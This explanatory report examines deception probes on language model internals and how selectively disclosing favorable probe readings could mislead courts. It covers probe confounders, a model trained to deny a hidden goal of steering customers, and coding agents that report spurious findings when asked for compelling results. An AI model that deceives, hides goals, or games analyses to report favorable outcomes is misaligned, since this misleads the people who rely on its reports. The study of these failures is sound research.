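# Selective Disclosure of Favorable Probe Readings and Discovery Obligations for AI Model Internals

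## Why one favorable probe reading can mislead

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce an answer. Over the past few years, researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations whether a model is lying. Some probes now do well in tests, so a probe result could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. A developer accused of deploying a chatbot that knowingly told a customer something false could cite a probe reading to argue that the model "believed" what it wrote.

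A company can privately run many probe analyses on its model. If it shows a court one favorable result and withholds the others, the court cannot tell how much weight that result deserves. The usual American remedy is discovery, the pretrial process in which each party can require the other to hand over relevant evidence. It is much less certain how far discovery extends to tests that a company ran on its own model.

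### From activations to a reading

Take one layer of a model and one token of its answer (a token is a word or part of a word). The activations at that point form a vector h, often thousands of numbers long. The linear probe, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe as the best-studied type, gives each of those numbers a weight, sums the weighted numbers and adds a constant:

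score = w · h + b

To find w and b, an analyst needs examples with known labels. A common method is to pair some answers with an instruction to be honest and others with an instruction to lie, then record the activations for both groups. The analyst uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting cases into two classes, to find the weights that best separate the groups. The analyst then sets a threshold, and the reading is "lie" for scores above it and "honest" for scores below it.

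In a toy model with three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), a probe with weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and bias b = −0.5 gives a score of 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. The reading is "lie" with a threshold of 0.5 but "honest" with a threshold of 0.7, although nothing inside the model has changed.

A reading belongs to a run, meaning one complete analysis with a fixed probe, training data, layer, set of tokens read and threshold. Each added choice multiplies the number of possible runs. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes probes at every layer, four strengths of regularization (a penalty that keeps the weights small) and, for one family of probes, six degrees of compression of the activations. The smallest model in that study has 26 layers, so crossing these three choices would give 26 × 4 × 6 = 624 candidate probes, even with the training data and threshold unchanged.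 Published lie detectors also read different tokens, as *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) documents. Some read the activations only after a follow-up question, whose wording is another choice. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried three wordings in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute.

An analyst can build dozens of distinct probes for one model, each with some claim to detect deception, because the probes need not all rely on the same internal signal. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on small open models to tell deceptive arguments from sincere ones. They then deleted the direction that the probe had used from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until new probes did no better than chance. They found about 20 directions related to deception in a model with 3 billion parameters,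 and nearly 100 in two larger models.

How the threshold is set can substantially change a probe's measured detection rate. Cooney and colleagues re-implemented a well-known probe from 2025 whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. They could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the released code and the written method. The code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all the calibration answers, while the written method called for an average score per answer. When they set the threshold as the written method describes, detection on the same role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

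### The honest-error defense

In a hypothetical dispute, a shop's website has a chatbot licensed from an AI developer. A customer asks whether a portable heater switches itself off when it tips over, and the chatbot answers that it does. The heater has no such switch. It tips over and burns the customer's floor, and the customer sues the developer, claiming that the chatbot had the correct information and wrote the falsehood to close the sale. The developer replies that the chatbot made a mistake by confusing the heater with an older version that did have the switch. As proof, the developer offers an exculpatory reading, a probe result of "honest" for the disputed sentence.

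The honest-error defense is that the statement was false but the model internally represented it as true. This presupposes that models have something like beliefs and that an analyst can find them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that detecting lies from internals relies on this richer, belief-based notion of lying. One could also call a model deceptive simply because it keeps misleading its users, whatever goes on inside it.

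Researchers have had to define lying for their own purposes. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and accept any of three grounds for attributing a belief to a model, none of which requires a probe. The first is clear evidence for the fact in the conversation itself, such as the heater's data sheet in the chatbot's instructions. The second is that the model gives the true answer once the analyst removes whatever pressure pushed it toward the false one. The third is that the model went through training in which it could not have done well without learning the fact. In the heater dispute, the second looks the most useful to the customer, who would want to put the same question to the same model many times without the sales instructions.

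The honest-error defense also matters only when the claim requires proof of knowledge. Fraud, for example, generally requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Even then, it is unclear whose knowledge counts, because a chatbot is not a legal person. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts have never needed to look into anyone's mind to find intent. Courts infer it from conduct and impute it to corporations, which have no minds, and Gervais and Nay would use the same doctrines to attribute the conduct of AI systems to identifiable human principals. On that view, a probe reading is at most one more piece of circumstantial evidence. They also observe that courts have begun to analyze AI systems as products, by their design and foreseeable use. In those cases, the defense helps the developer little and may hurt, because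 a chatbot that has a wrong safety feature firmly stored looks like a defective product.

The available error rates usually don't cover honest mistakes, because researchers usually measure how well a probe separates lies from honest answers that are also correct. The prompted test set of Cooney and colleagues, for instance, keeps only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The heater dispute requires distinguishing a lie from an honest mistake, when both are false. A probe that responds partly to instructions to lie, or to falsehood itself, could do very well on the test set but have quite different error rates on honest mistakes.

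### What selection does to the evidence

Suppose someone has measured the right comparison and found that a probe reads "honest" for 90% of honest errors and 10% of lies. The likelihood ratio of an "honest" reading is its probability if the chatbot made an honest error divided by its probability if the chatbot lied, or 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so a judge who started at even odds should move to 9 to 1, or 90%, in favor of honest error. Researchers report error rates in this range. On GLM 5.1, a large open-weight model, the best single-layer detector of Cooney and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.91.

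If the developer makes n independent runs and reports one that reads "honest", the judge learns only that at least one of the n runs came out that way. The probability of that is 1 − 0.1ⁿ if the chatbot erred and 1 − 0.9ⁿ if it lied. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the first probability to the second.

| Independent runs | Chance of at least one "honest" reading if the chatbot lied | Likelihood ratio | Probability of honest error, from even odds |
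|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 1.14 | 53% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 1.005 | 50% |

A judge who does not know of the other runs will still multiply by 9.

The legal scholar Jonah Gelbach worked through the same problem for hired experts in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure* (2014). His example is a soil test that detects real contamination 75% of the time. The owner of contaminated land has a 25% chance of a clean result from one test, a 58% chance of at least one clean result from three tests, and a 99% chance from sixteen. These odds are the same whether one expert runs the test sixteen times or sixteen experts run it once each. Gelbach calls the second practice expert mining.

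With a better probe, it takes more runs before a selected favorable reading loses most of its value as evidence, but it still happens. Researchers disagree about how good current probes are. When Cooney and colleagues moved from models prompted to lie to models trained to lie, the median balanced accuracy of their two activation probes fell to 0.52 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. They concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. A few months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported larger probes that work well in that setting. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying. The probe flagged 94% of the lying denials and 3% of the honest ones. An "honest" reading from such a probe is therefore about 16 times as likely for an honest denial as for a lying one (0.97 / 0.06). If the reading is picked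 from twenty independent runs, that ratio falls to about 1.4.

Real runs are not independent. Probes on neighboring layers, trained on the same examples, tend to make the same mistakes, so twenty of them may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. Suppose that all twenty runs share a single outcome half the time and behave independently the other half. The ratio for one selected "honest" reading is then about 1.9, which raises even odds to a probability of 66%. That ratio is more favorable to the developer than the 1.14 for fully independent runs, but still far below the 9 for a single unselected reading. Selection would leave the ratio at 9 only if every run always gave the same result.

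Knowing all the results brings the information back. With the 90/10 probe and independent runs, each "honest" reading multiplies the odds of honest error by 9 and each "lie" reading divides them by 9. A developer with one "honest" and four "lie" readings holds a set with a combined ratio of 1 to 729, strong evidence that the chatbot lied. A developer with four "honest" readings and one "lie" has 729 to 1 the other way. Both could have shown the court exactly the same single reading. (Correlation shrinks such products drastically. Under the half-shared assumption, five "honest" readings out of five are worth about 15, where independence would make them worth 59,049.)

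Disclosing only the number of runs helps the court less. The judge can then replace 9 with 2.4, but cannot distinguish the two developers. Gelbach discusses both kinds of disclosure for experts. Judge Richard Posner proposed making lawyers name every expert they approached, and a stronger rule would also require disclosure of the unused experts' reports. Gelbach also shows that conflicting results need not cancel out. Suppose a soil test gives false alarms on 5% of clean samples and misses 20% of contaminated ones. One positive and one negative result together lower the probability of clean soil from 50% to 23%, because a miss is more likely than a false alarm. Gelbach thinks that, with full disclosure, it is not at all clear that consulting many experts is bad, since a court that knows of more opinions can decide more accurately.

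### Concealment and good faith

A developer who sees four "lie" readings and tells its lawyers to bury them has obviously concealed evidence, but most selection is probably more mundane. Suppose an engineer at the heater chatbot's developer runs a probe and gets "lie". Surprised, she checks the code and finds that the threshold came from the wrong set of examples. She corrects it and gets "lie" again, then notices that the chosen layer performs poorly on this model. She switches to a better layer, gets "honest", and stops because nothing looks wrong. Every step was defensible, and the calibration discrepancy that Cooney and colleagues found shows that such errors do occur in careful work. But she would not have looked for an error if the first reading had been "honest". Her final reading is no stronger as evidence than if she had done the same three runs in bad faith, because its weight depends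 on when she would have stopped. Her motive is relevant to whether a court should punish anyone.

Researchers also routinely take multiple looks, even with no lawsuit at stake. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* gives its headline results for the best layer of each model. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a study of internal directions linked to lying, states that its layer-by-layer and cross-model checks are not corrected for multiple comparisons, meaning they are not adjusted for the number of looks. Readers can allow for this because the paper discloses it. Lawyers also have respectable reasons to go through several experts. Gelbach mentions a first expert who wrote a poor report or was bad at explaining her opinions aloud. Christopher Robertson, in a reply to Gelbach, treats expert mining as one part of a broader problem of expert bias. An analyst who wants her client to win can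 lean toward "honest" even in a single run.

Searching through many probes can be harmless. If an analyst tries 600 probes on labeled examples, keeps the one that performs best, and only then applies it to the disputed sentence, she has chosen it for its accuracy rather than for its answer. The harm comes from choosing a probe after seeing the results on the disputed sentence. An outsider who sees only the final reading cannot tell which order she followed.

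### Discovery, burden of proof and expert evidence

In US federal courts, as Gelbach describes the rules, each party must name the experts it expects to call at trial. Those experts must normally provide a written report with their opinions, the basis for them and the data they considered, and the other side may question them under oath before trial. If the developer's own witness made all twenty runs, the customer's lawyers have a fair chance of finding out. Experts whom a party hires but does not call are almost exempt from these rules. The other side can find out what they know or think only in narrow cases, chiefly by showing "exceptional circumstances". Trial courts have disagreed about whether shopping for experts qualifies. A federal court in Louisiana held in 1990 that it did, and one in Alabama later rejected that view. The protection of work product, material prepared for litigation,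 can also prevent disclosure. So if the developer hires five analysts for one run each and calls the one whose run returned "honest", the customer may never hear of the other four.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence leaves the matter open. In an ordinary civil case the person suing, here the customer, must show that the claim is more than 50% likely to be true. Suppose chat logs and sales instructions have brought the probability of a lie to 70%. One "honest" reading taken at face value cuts that to about 21%, and the developer wins. If the developer picked the reading from twenty independent runs, the proper figure is about 67%, and the customer wins. Gelbach points out that mining is usually easier for the side without the burden, because conventional tests allow more misses to keep false alarms rare. Lie detectors are often set up this way. A probe with 1% false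 alarms that catches 73.2% of lies, like the one with the corrected threshold, gives the developer a 79% chance of at least one "honest" reading in five independent runs on a real lie. A customer who makes five runs on an honest mistake has about a 5% chance of getting at least one "lie" reading.

A judge decides whether a jury may hear expert evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* require the testimony to help the jury, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Gelbach argues that a test repeated until it gives the desired answer fails these requirements, because it will produce that answer almost regardless of the facts. The same argument should apply to probes with little change. But an opponent can use it only if they know about the repetitions, and if a party hires several experts, each can truthfully testify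 to having run one test.

### No court ruling so far

No court appears to have ruled on a probe reading of a language model. Web and preprint searches in October 2026 found no case in which a party had offered one, though they could easily have missed a filing in a trial court. The closest dispute they found concerns a different technique, using one language model to test whether another memorizes authors' styles and works. *Authors* (2026), an August report from the legal news service Mealey's, covers a proposed class action in San Francisco in which authors were defending an expert who had used this technique. They told the judge that relying on a language model for testing was no reason to exclude the expert's opinion.

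A proposed federal rule for machine output has also stalled. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness (McLane Middleton's *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?* quotes the text). The advisory committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that it could not take effect for more than three years. In June, according to the law firm Proskauer, the committee above it sent the proposal back for revision and further study. Even if adopted, the rule would do little about selective disclosure, because its text does not mention other runs and a developer would almost certainly have an expert explain a probe reading, which would put the reading outside the rule.

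## How much readings depend on the analyst's choices: eight lie detectors and 15,840 circuit analyses

Choosing among runs helps a party only if defensible runs disagree. Two preprints from August and September 2026 measured how much such analyses disagree. One compared published lie-detection probes on the same answers. The other studied circuits, a different kind of interpretability evidence, and counted how often the conclusion changed across thousands of combinations of settings.

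### Eight probes on the same answers

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Maximilian von Klinski and three colleagues told three open-weight models to play fifteen characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each character got about 100 yes-or-no questions on which the character's beliefs conflict with reality. The models also answered every question as an ordinary assistant. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered wrongly, which left 1,486. Each model gave one true and one false answer to each of these questions, for a total of 8,916 answers.

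Whether a model lies when it speaks in character is debatable. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, even if the character believes the answer. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since users see the same false content whatever the character believes.

All eight probes are linear and differ mainly in the examples that their developers used to find the weights:

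- One learned from simple true and false facts about cities and Spanish words. The researchers tested it in two versions, one trained on bare statements and one on statements in chat format.
- Two learned from facts that followed either an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be untruthful. One of them takes the main direction in which the two groups of activations differ, and the other uses logistic regression.
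- One learned from short role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth.
- The probe of Cooney and colleagues reads the activations while the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?".
- One learned from DolusChat, a dataset of 129,776 true and false replies in which both kinds follow the same prompts.
- Two use almost no data. Each compares the activations for "yes" and "no" after a single question, either "Are you a helpful AI?" or "Are you being deceptive?".

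The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen true answer as more honest than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always reverses the order scores 0.

In the simplest test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. Most of the older probes do well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer follows a prompt like "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", and every true one follows "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the prompt. The shared-persona test removes this clue by placing both answers after the character's prompt. On this test, the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, meaning it rated the false answer as the more honest one in about two-thirds of comparisons. The probe scored 0.991 when the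 researchers placed the same two sets of answers after the assistant's prompt, so placing answers after a prompt that did not produce them does not by itself explain the drop.

### What the probes may be detecting instead

The researchers suspected that probes might be picking up confounders, features that usually accompany truth in the training examples, instead of truth itself. They built three tests in which a probe that relied on a suspected confounder would give the wrong answer.

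The likelihood test concerns the probability a model assigns to an answer. Models usually assign higher probability to their honest answers, as they did in 83% of the pairs in the role-play data. For the test, the researchers wrote a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After sixteen rounds, mostly answered wrongly, the model assigns higher probability to the wrong answer to the next question than to the right one.

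In the persona-belief test, the model has to play someone with a private false belief, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her, and the probe has to compare the answers 42 and 13.

In the compliance test, following the instructions conflicts with telling the truth. The prompt requires an answer in square brackets, and the probe then compares a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong sum in square brackets.

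The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows:

| Training examples of the probe | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, bare statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Facts, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honesty instructions, main direction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honesty instructions, regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
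| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Are you being deceptive?" probe rates every false answer like Nora's 13 as more honest than every true answer. Four other probes always or almost always rate the true answers as more honest. When a false answer is in the required brackets, every older probe except "Are you being deceptive?" tends to rate it as more honest than the correct answer. This exception is only a limited success, because the probe also gives inverted results on other tests. Its developers had already flipped its direction once because the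 flipped version worked better in their experiments.

The researchers say the compliance failures occur because developers train models to be honest. A dishonest answer therefore usually also breaks a rule, and a probe may learn to detect the rule-breaking.

Compliance is probably the most relevant of the three tests for the heater dispute. If the sales instructions told the chatbot to assure customers that every heater has the latest safety features, the chatbot would be following them by making the false statement, and a probe that tracks obedience would lean toward "honest" when the chatbot lied on orders. AUROC doesn't measure how often the probe would read "honest", because it measures only the ranking of answers, and the reading also depends on the threshold.

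A probe's score on one model is also a poor predictor of its score on another. On the persona-belief test, the chat-format facts probe scored 0.791 on Llama 3.3 70B, 0.000 on Gemma 3 27B and 1.000 on Gemma 4 31B. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confounder tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the shared-persona test. The researchers conclude that there are probably other confounders they have not identified.

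The researchers' usual rule for selecting a layer led to layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes, which looked suspiciously early. To give these probes a better chance, they selected later layers using a separate role-play dataset, as the probes' developers had done. For the regression probe trained on honesty instructions, moving from layer 4 to layer 22 raised the score with original prompts from 0.645 to 0.862 and lowered the compliance score from 0.520 to 0.170. The paper reports results for both layers, but an expert could report only one and defend either choice.

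### Evidence that probes can work

The new probe in the last row of the table shows that the failures are not inevitable. It was trained on the same kind of facts as the chat-format probe, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly. The training data include both the obedient false answer and the disobedient true one, labeled by whether they are true, so obedience no longer predicts the label. On the two Gemma models, the probe scored between 0.900 and 0.988 with original prompts and with a shared persona. The researchers acknowledge that the perfect confounder scores are partly a product of design, because they built the training data to break those links. The shared-persona result is better evidence. The probe was weaker on fictional worlds, scoring only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on Gemma 3. The study also covers only single questions, not long conversations, and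 no model with more than 70 billion parameters.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used more data and larger probes. They trained four probe designs on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 groups of data and tested them on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text alone. In one test, they confirmed that a model gave the same answer to a question in all ten neutral trials, then hinted at a different answer. On most of the larger models, the best probes almost perfectly distinguished answers that went against the model's belief from answers that matched it. In another test, they asked models developed in China politically sensitive questions, and all four designs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest.

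Their results also suggest that an analyst gains less by picking among probes for a favorable reading when the probes are good and the model is large. On a test of covert sabotage by AI agents, the wording of the follow-up question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on models of the same family with 9 billion or more. The four designs were within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models; the exception was Kimi K3, where they ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. This is evidence against the worry about selection, but it is not conclusive, because two probes with the same AUROC can still make their mistakes on different sentences, and a lawsuit may depend on one sentence.

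The researchers in that study trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free-tier customers. When an enterprise customer asked about the hidden goal, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When a free-tier customer asked, it flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may "believe" that it has no such goal. If so, the denial may be honest from that persona's perspective, and the probe may be right not to flag it. A better probe would not settle whether these unflagged denials were lies.

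*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* measures every answer against the ordinary assistant, whatever the persona believes. The developer of the heater chatbot would have reason to prefer a definition based on the salesperson persona's beliefs, because it could then present a probe that follows those beliefs as accurate. Von Klinski's team would count the same behavior as a failure.

### 15,840 searches for a circuit

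A circuit is a small part of a model's internal wiring that researchers believe produces a particular behavior. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The task, a standard test case in the field, was to complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the receipt to" with "Anna". To find the circuit, an analyst takes each of the model's 32,491 internal connections, estimates how much worse the answer would be if that connection carried a different signal, and keeps the connections that matter most.

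This leaves many choices open. The analyst has to decide what replaces the normal signal, how to measure the damage to the answer, and how much damage a connection must cause to be included. Mahale varied seven such choices, taking every option from published software:

- the objective that guides the search (7 options)
- the way of replacing the signal (7)
- the altered prompts that supply the replacement (4, used by five of the seven replacement methods)
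- the measure of damage (4)
- the threshold for inclusion (3)
- the wording of the prompts (2)
- the random seed, which picks the sample of prompts (5)

Running and reporting every defensible combination is called a multiverse analysis, after a method from psychology. Mahale's plan, fixed and deposited before the main experiment, had 18,480 combinations. One search objective crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. No connection met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so only 7,561 produced a circuit and a claim.

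The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work, and a provider might want to include a circuit in that documentation. With this regulatory use in mind, Mahale had a fixed computer program turn each circuit into one of nine short statements about where the behavior is located (in early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed).

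The flip rate, F, is the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, lead to different statements. If N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that lead to statement c, then

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Suppose three of five analyses point to early layers and the other two point to late layers. The sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 and the denominator is 5 × 4 = 20, so F is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6.

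For the 7,561 analyses of GPT-2 small, F was 73.2%, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine statements. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behavior is distributed and located mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it is sparse and located in late layers. An honest analyst could have filed either of these contradictory statements.

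Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding whether such a claim is "filable", or stable enough to submit to a regulator. At a tolerance of α, the most common statement must come from at least 1 − α of the analyses. Tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% therefore require shares of 95%, 90% and 80%, all far above 41.1%. Vaguer statements did better but still failed. The coarsest, with only two possible versions, reached 72.9%.

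A regulator might respond by prescribing one of the choices. The choice of how to measure damage to the answer had the most influence. When Mahale compared only analyses that used the same measure, F fell from 73.2% to 59.4%. Standardizing any other single choice lowered F by at most about three percentage points, and the random seed made almost no difference.

### How much weight the flip rate can bear

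The size of the circuit had a much larger effect than any of the seven choices. Size results from those choices, but it affects the statement directly because the statement describes how widely the behavior is spread. Among circuits of equal size, F was only 27.5%. Randomly drawn circuits of equal size had a flip rate of 42.3%, so the search was finding something real about the model. When Mahale also removed any mention of spread from the statement, F was 27.1%, still above the preregistered threshold of 20% for instability.

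Mahale tested whether the different circuits could be interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism by comparing which examples each circuit answered correctly. The circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, but almost all of this agreement would be expected by chance, given their overall success rates. Half of all pairs of circuits also shared no more than about 4% of their connections.

The study has serious limits. It covers one small, old model and one task, and it has a single author. Mahale had planned a replication on a second small model but had not yet run it. Just over half of the surviving analyses also come from one measure of damage, because the threshold removed almost none of that measure's analyses but between 63% and 78% of those for each of the other three.

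The 73.2% figure also doesn't measure how often probe readings would flip. A probe has only two possible readings, so even if the runs split evenly between them, the flip rate would be only about 50%. But the filability rule would be easy to apply to probes. An expert would list the defensible runs, apply each to the disputed sentence, and report the share that gave an "honest" reading.

The filability rule measures agreement, and probes can agree because they share a flaw, so a high share would not prove that the reading is right. In the compliance test on Llama 3.3 70B, eight of the nine older probe versions tended to rate the obedient false answer as more honest than the true one. If each counted once, 89% would favor the false answer, enough to pass the rule at a 20% tolerance.

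### Testing a method where there is nothing to find

Analysts can catch a shared flaw by running the analysis on something that cannot have the property in question. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis did not correct for how many spots it examined.

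*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this with some success. The researchers note that a standard correction for the number of comparisons would remove the false correlations. They are more concerned with results that are far better than chance but not much better than what the same method achieves on a random network.

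The paper therefore recommends comparing each finding with results from randomized versions of the same model. Twenty versions are enough in principle, because the real model's result would be stronger than all of theirs by luck only 1 time in 21, just under the conventional 5%. Such tests often need little computation, because the analyst can scramble parts of an existing model instead of training a new one. An opposing expert could ask for this test in the heater case. If the developer's probe separated true from false answers equally well on a scrambled model, its accuracy would be weak evidence of what the real model had learned.

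The researchers consider the deeper problem to be that several incompatible explanations may fit a model equally well. Neither randomized models nor more data of the same kind would help to choose between them. The researchers recommend reporting all the explanations that fit. They concede that an analyst can define the question so that her favorite explanation wins. Their framework does not prevent this, but it requires her to disclose how she defined the question.

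A probe can also recover a fact from a model's activations even if the fact played no part in the model's behavior, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. In the heater dispute, a probe of the activations for the false sentence might find a trace of the correct fact, that the heater has no switch. The customer's expert could argue that the chatbot therefore knew the fact. The developer's expert could reply that the chatbot never used it, and the probe alone could not show which expert was right.

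### AI agents make extra runs cheap

Trying hundreds of analyses used to take a lot of skilled labor. AI agents, systems that can write and run code on their own, can now do much of that work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes agents that carry out a whole probing analysis, including the choice of layers and tokens, without human involvement. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents search more than 131,000 internal features of one model for those that match a given concept.

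The cost can be low. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly revised and tested a piece of modeling software, usually for 50 to 200 rounds. The researchers estimate that anyone could repeat the experiments that used Claude Code with three months of a $100 subscription. This figure is only a rough guide because they were developing statistical models that are easy to understand, not probes for language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's explanation of a circuit can appear to match a human expert's when the evaluation used to compare them is unreliable.

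Agents also select results without anyone telling them to cheat. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A valid test would give a statistically significant result 5% of the time, but the agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time. Some tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this did not fix the problem, because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data. With real data on immigration and support for welfare, one agent explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. This resembles the engineer who checks her code only after an unwelcome reading, except that an agent can repeat the cycle hundreds of times.

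The analyst's instructions also affect the results. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had agents test fixed hypotheses on three datasets in nearly 5,000 runs. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to hunt for supporting results. The second group reported support 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible had little effect. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the runs from the most aggressive group, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap in reported support but did not eliminate it.

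*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found a weaker effect. The researchers told two coding agents to choose the defensible analysis whose result was closest to the hypothesis. The estimates hardly changed, but one agent's overall verdict flipped, partly because it adopted a looser rule for what counts as support. The equivalent for a probe would be to keep the same scores but change the threshold.

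None of these experiments involved lie-detection probes, so they show how agents analyze data in general. Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a remedy that would be impossible with a human analyst: they reset the agent and rerun it on many subsamples of the data. If it chooses the same analysis more often when the result looks favorable, they adjust the reported result. The method assumes that nobody changed the agent's instructions after seeing the results, which a litigant might well have done. It would also be hard to apply to a dispute about one sentence, which can't be divided into subsamples. An expert could perhaps run the agent on other sentences, some true and some false, and check whether it switches probes whenever the first reading is "lie".

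### What a free choice of run is worth

Suppose the heater chatbot runs on Llama 3.3 70B and its developer may use any published probe. Four of the older probes have AUROCs above 0.90 on role-playing models with the original prompts: the role-play probe, the DolusChat probe, the "Did you lie?" probe and one of the probes trained on honesty instructions. An expert could truthfully cite any of these scores. On the shared-persona test, three of the four still score above 0.80, but the "Did you lie?" probe scores 0.328, so a developer whose chatbot lied while playing a salesperson would have good reason to try it.

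The developer might not even have to search for a favorable reading, because all four conventional probes score below 0.5 on the compliance test. If the false sentence followed the sales instructions, all four could well lean toward "honest". A court that ordered the developer to disclose every run would then see four results that agree and might reasonably find them persuasive. To expose the error, the customer would need a probe trained to separate truth from obedience, or at least a test of the developer's probes on lies that follow instructions.

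The customer has less freedom to choose, because running a probe requires access to the model's activations. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Llama, but reproducing the activations for the disputed sentence also requires the exact instructions and conversation. With a closed model, the customer cannot run any probe unless the developer provides access or a court orders it.

Automation may make past searches easier to reconstruct. An engineer working by hand might not remember every threshold she tried, but an agent normally leaves code and a log of its steps, if the developer keeps them. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose the exact prompts as well, since a request to find supporting evidence can change the outcome. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), which presents a tool for mapping the choices in large collections of AI-generated analyses, describes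 "silent decisions" that appear in an analysis's code but not in its written report. A developer that disclosed only its experts' reports, and not the code, could therefore leave out some of the choices without meaning to.

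## What developers' own safety reports say about model internals

AI companies already publish some analyses of their models' internals, mostly in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. A system card describes a model's general tendencies, so it cannot establish whether a particular sentence was a lie, but it shows what the developer was willing to report without a court order.

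### Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, on September 1, 2026. The card has more than 200 pages, and about four of them are a section called "White-box analyses of model internals", meaning analyses that look inside the model instead of only at what it writes. The section is in a part of the card about the reliability of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which studies whether the model misbehaves. Anthropic therefore seems to use internal analyses mainly to check its behavioral tests.

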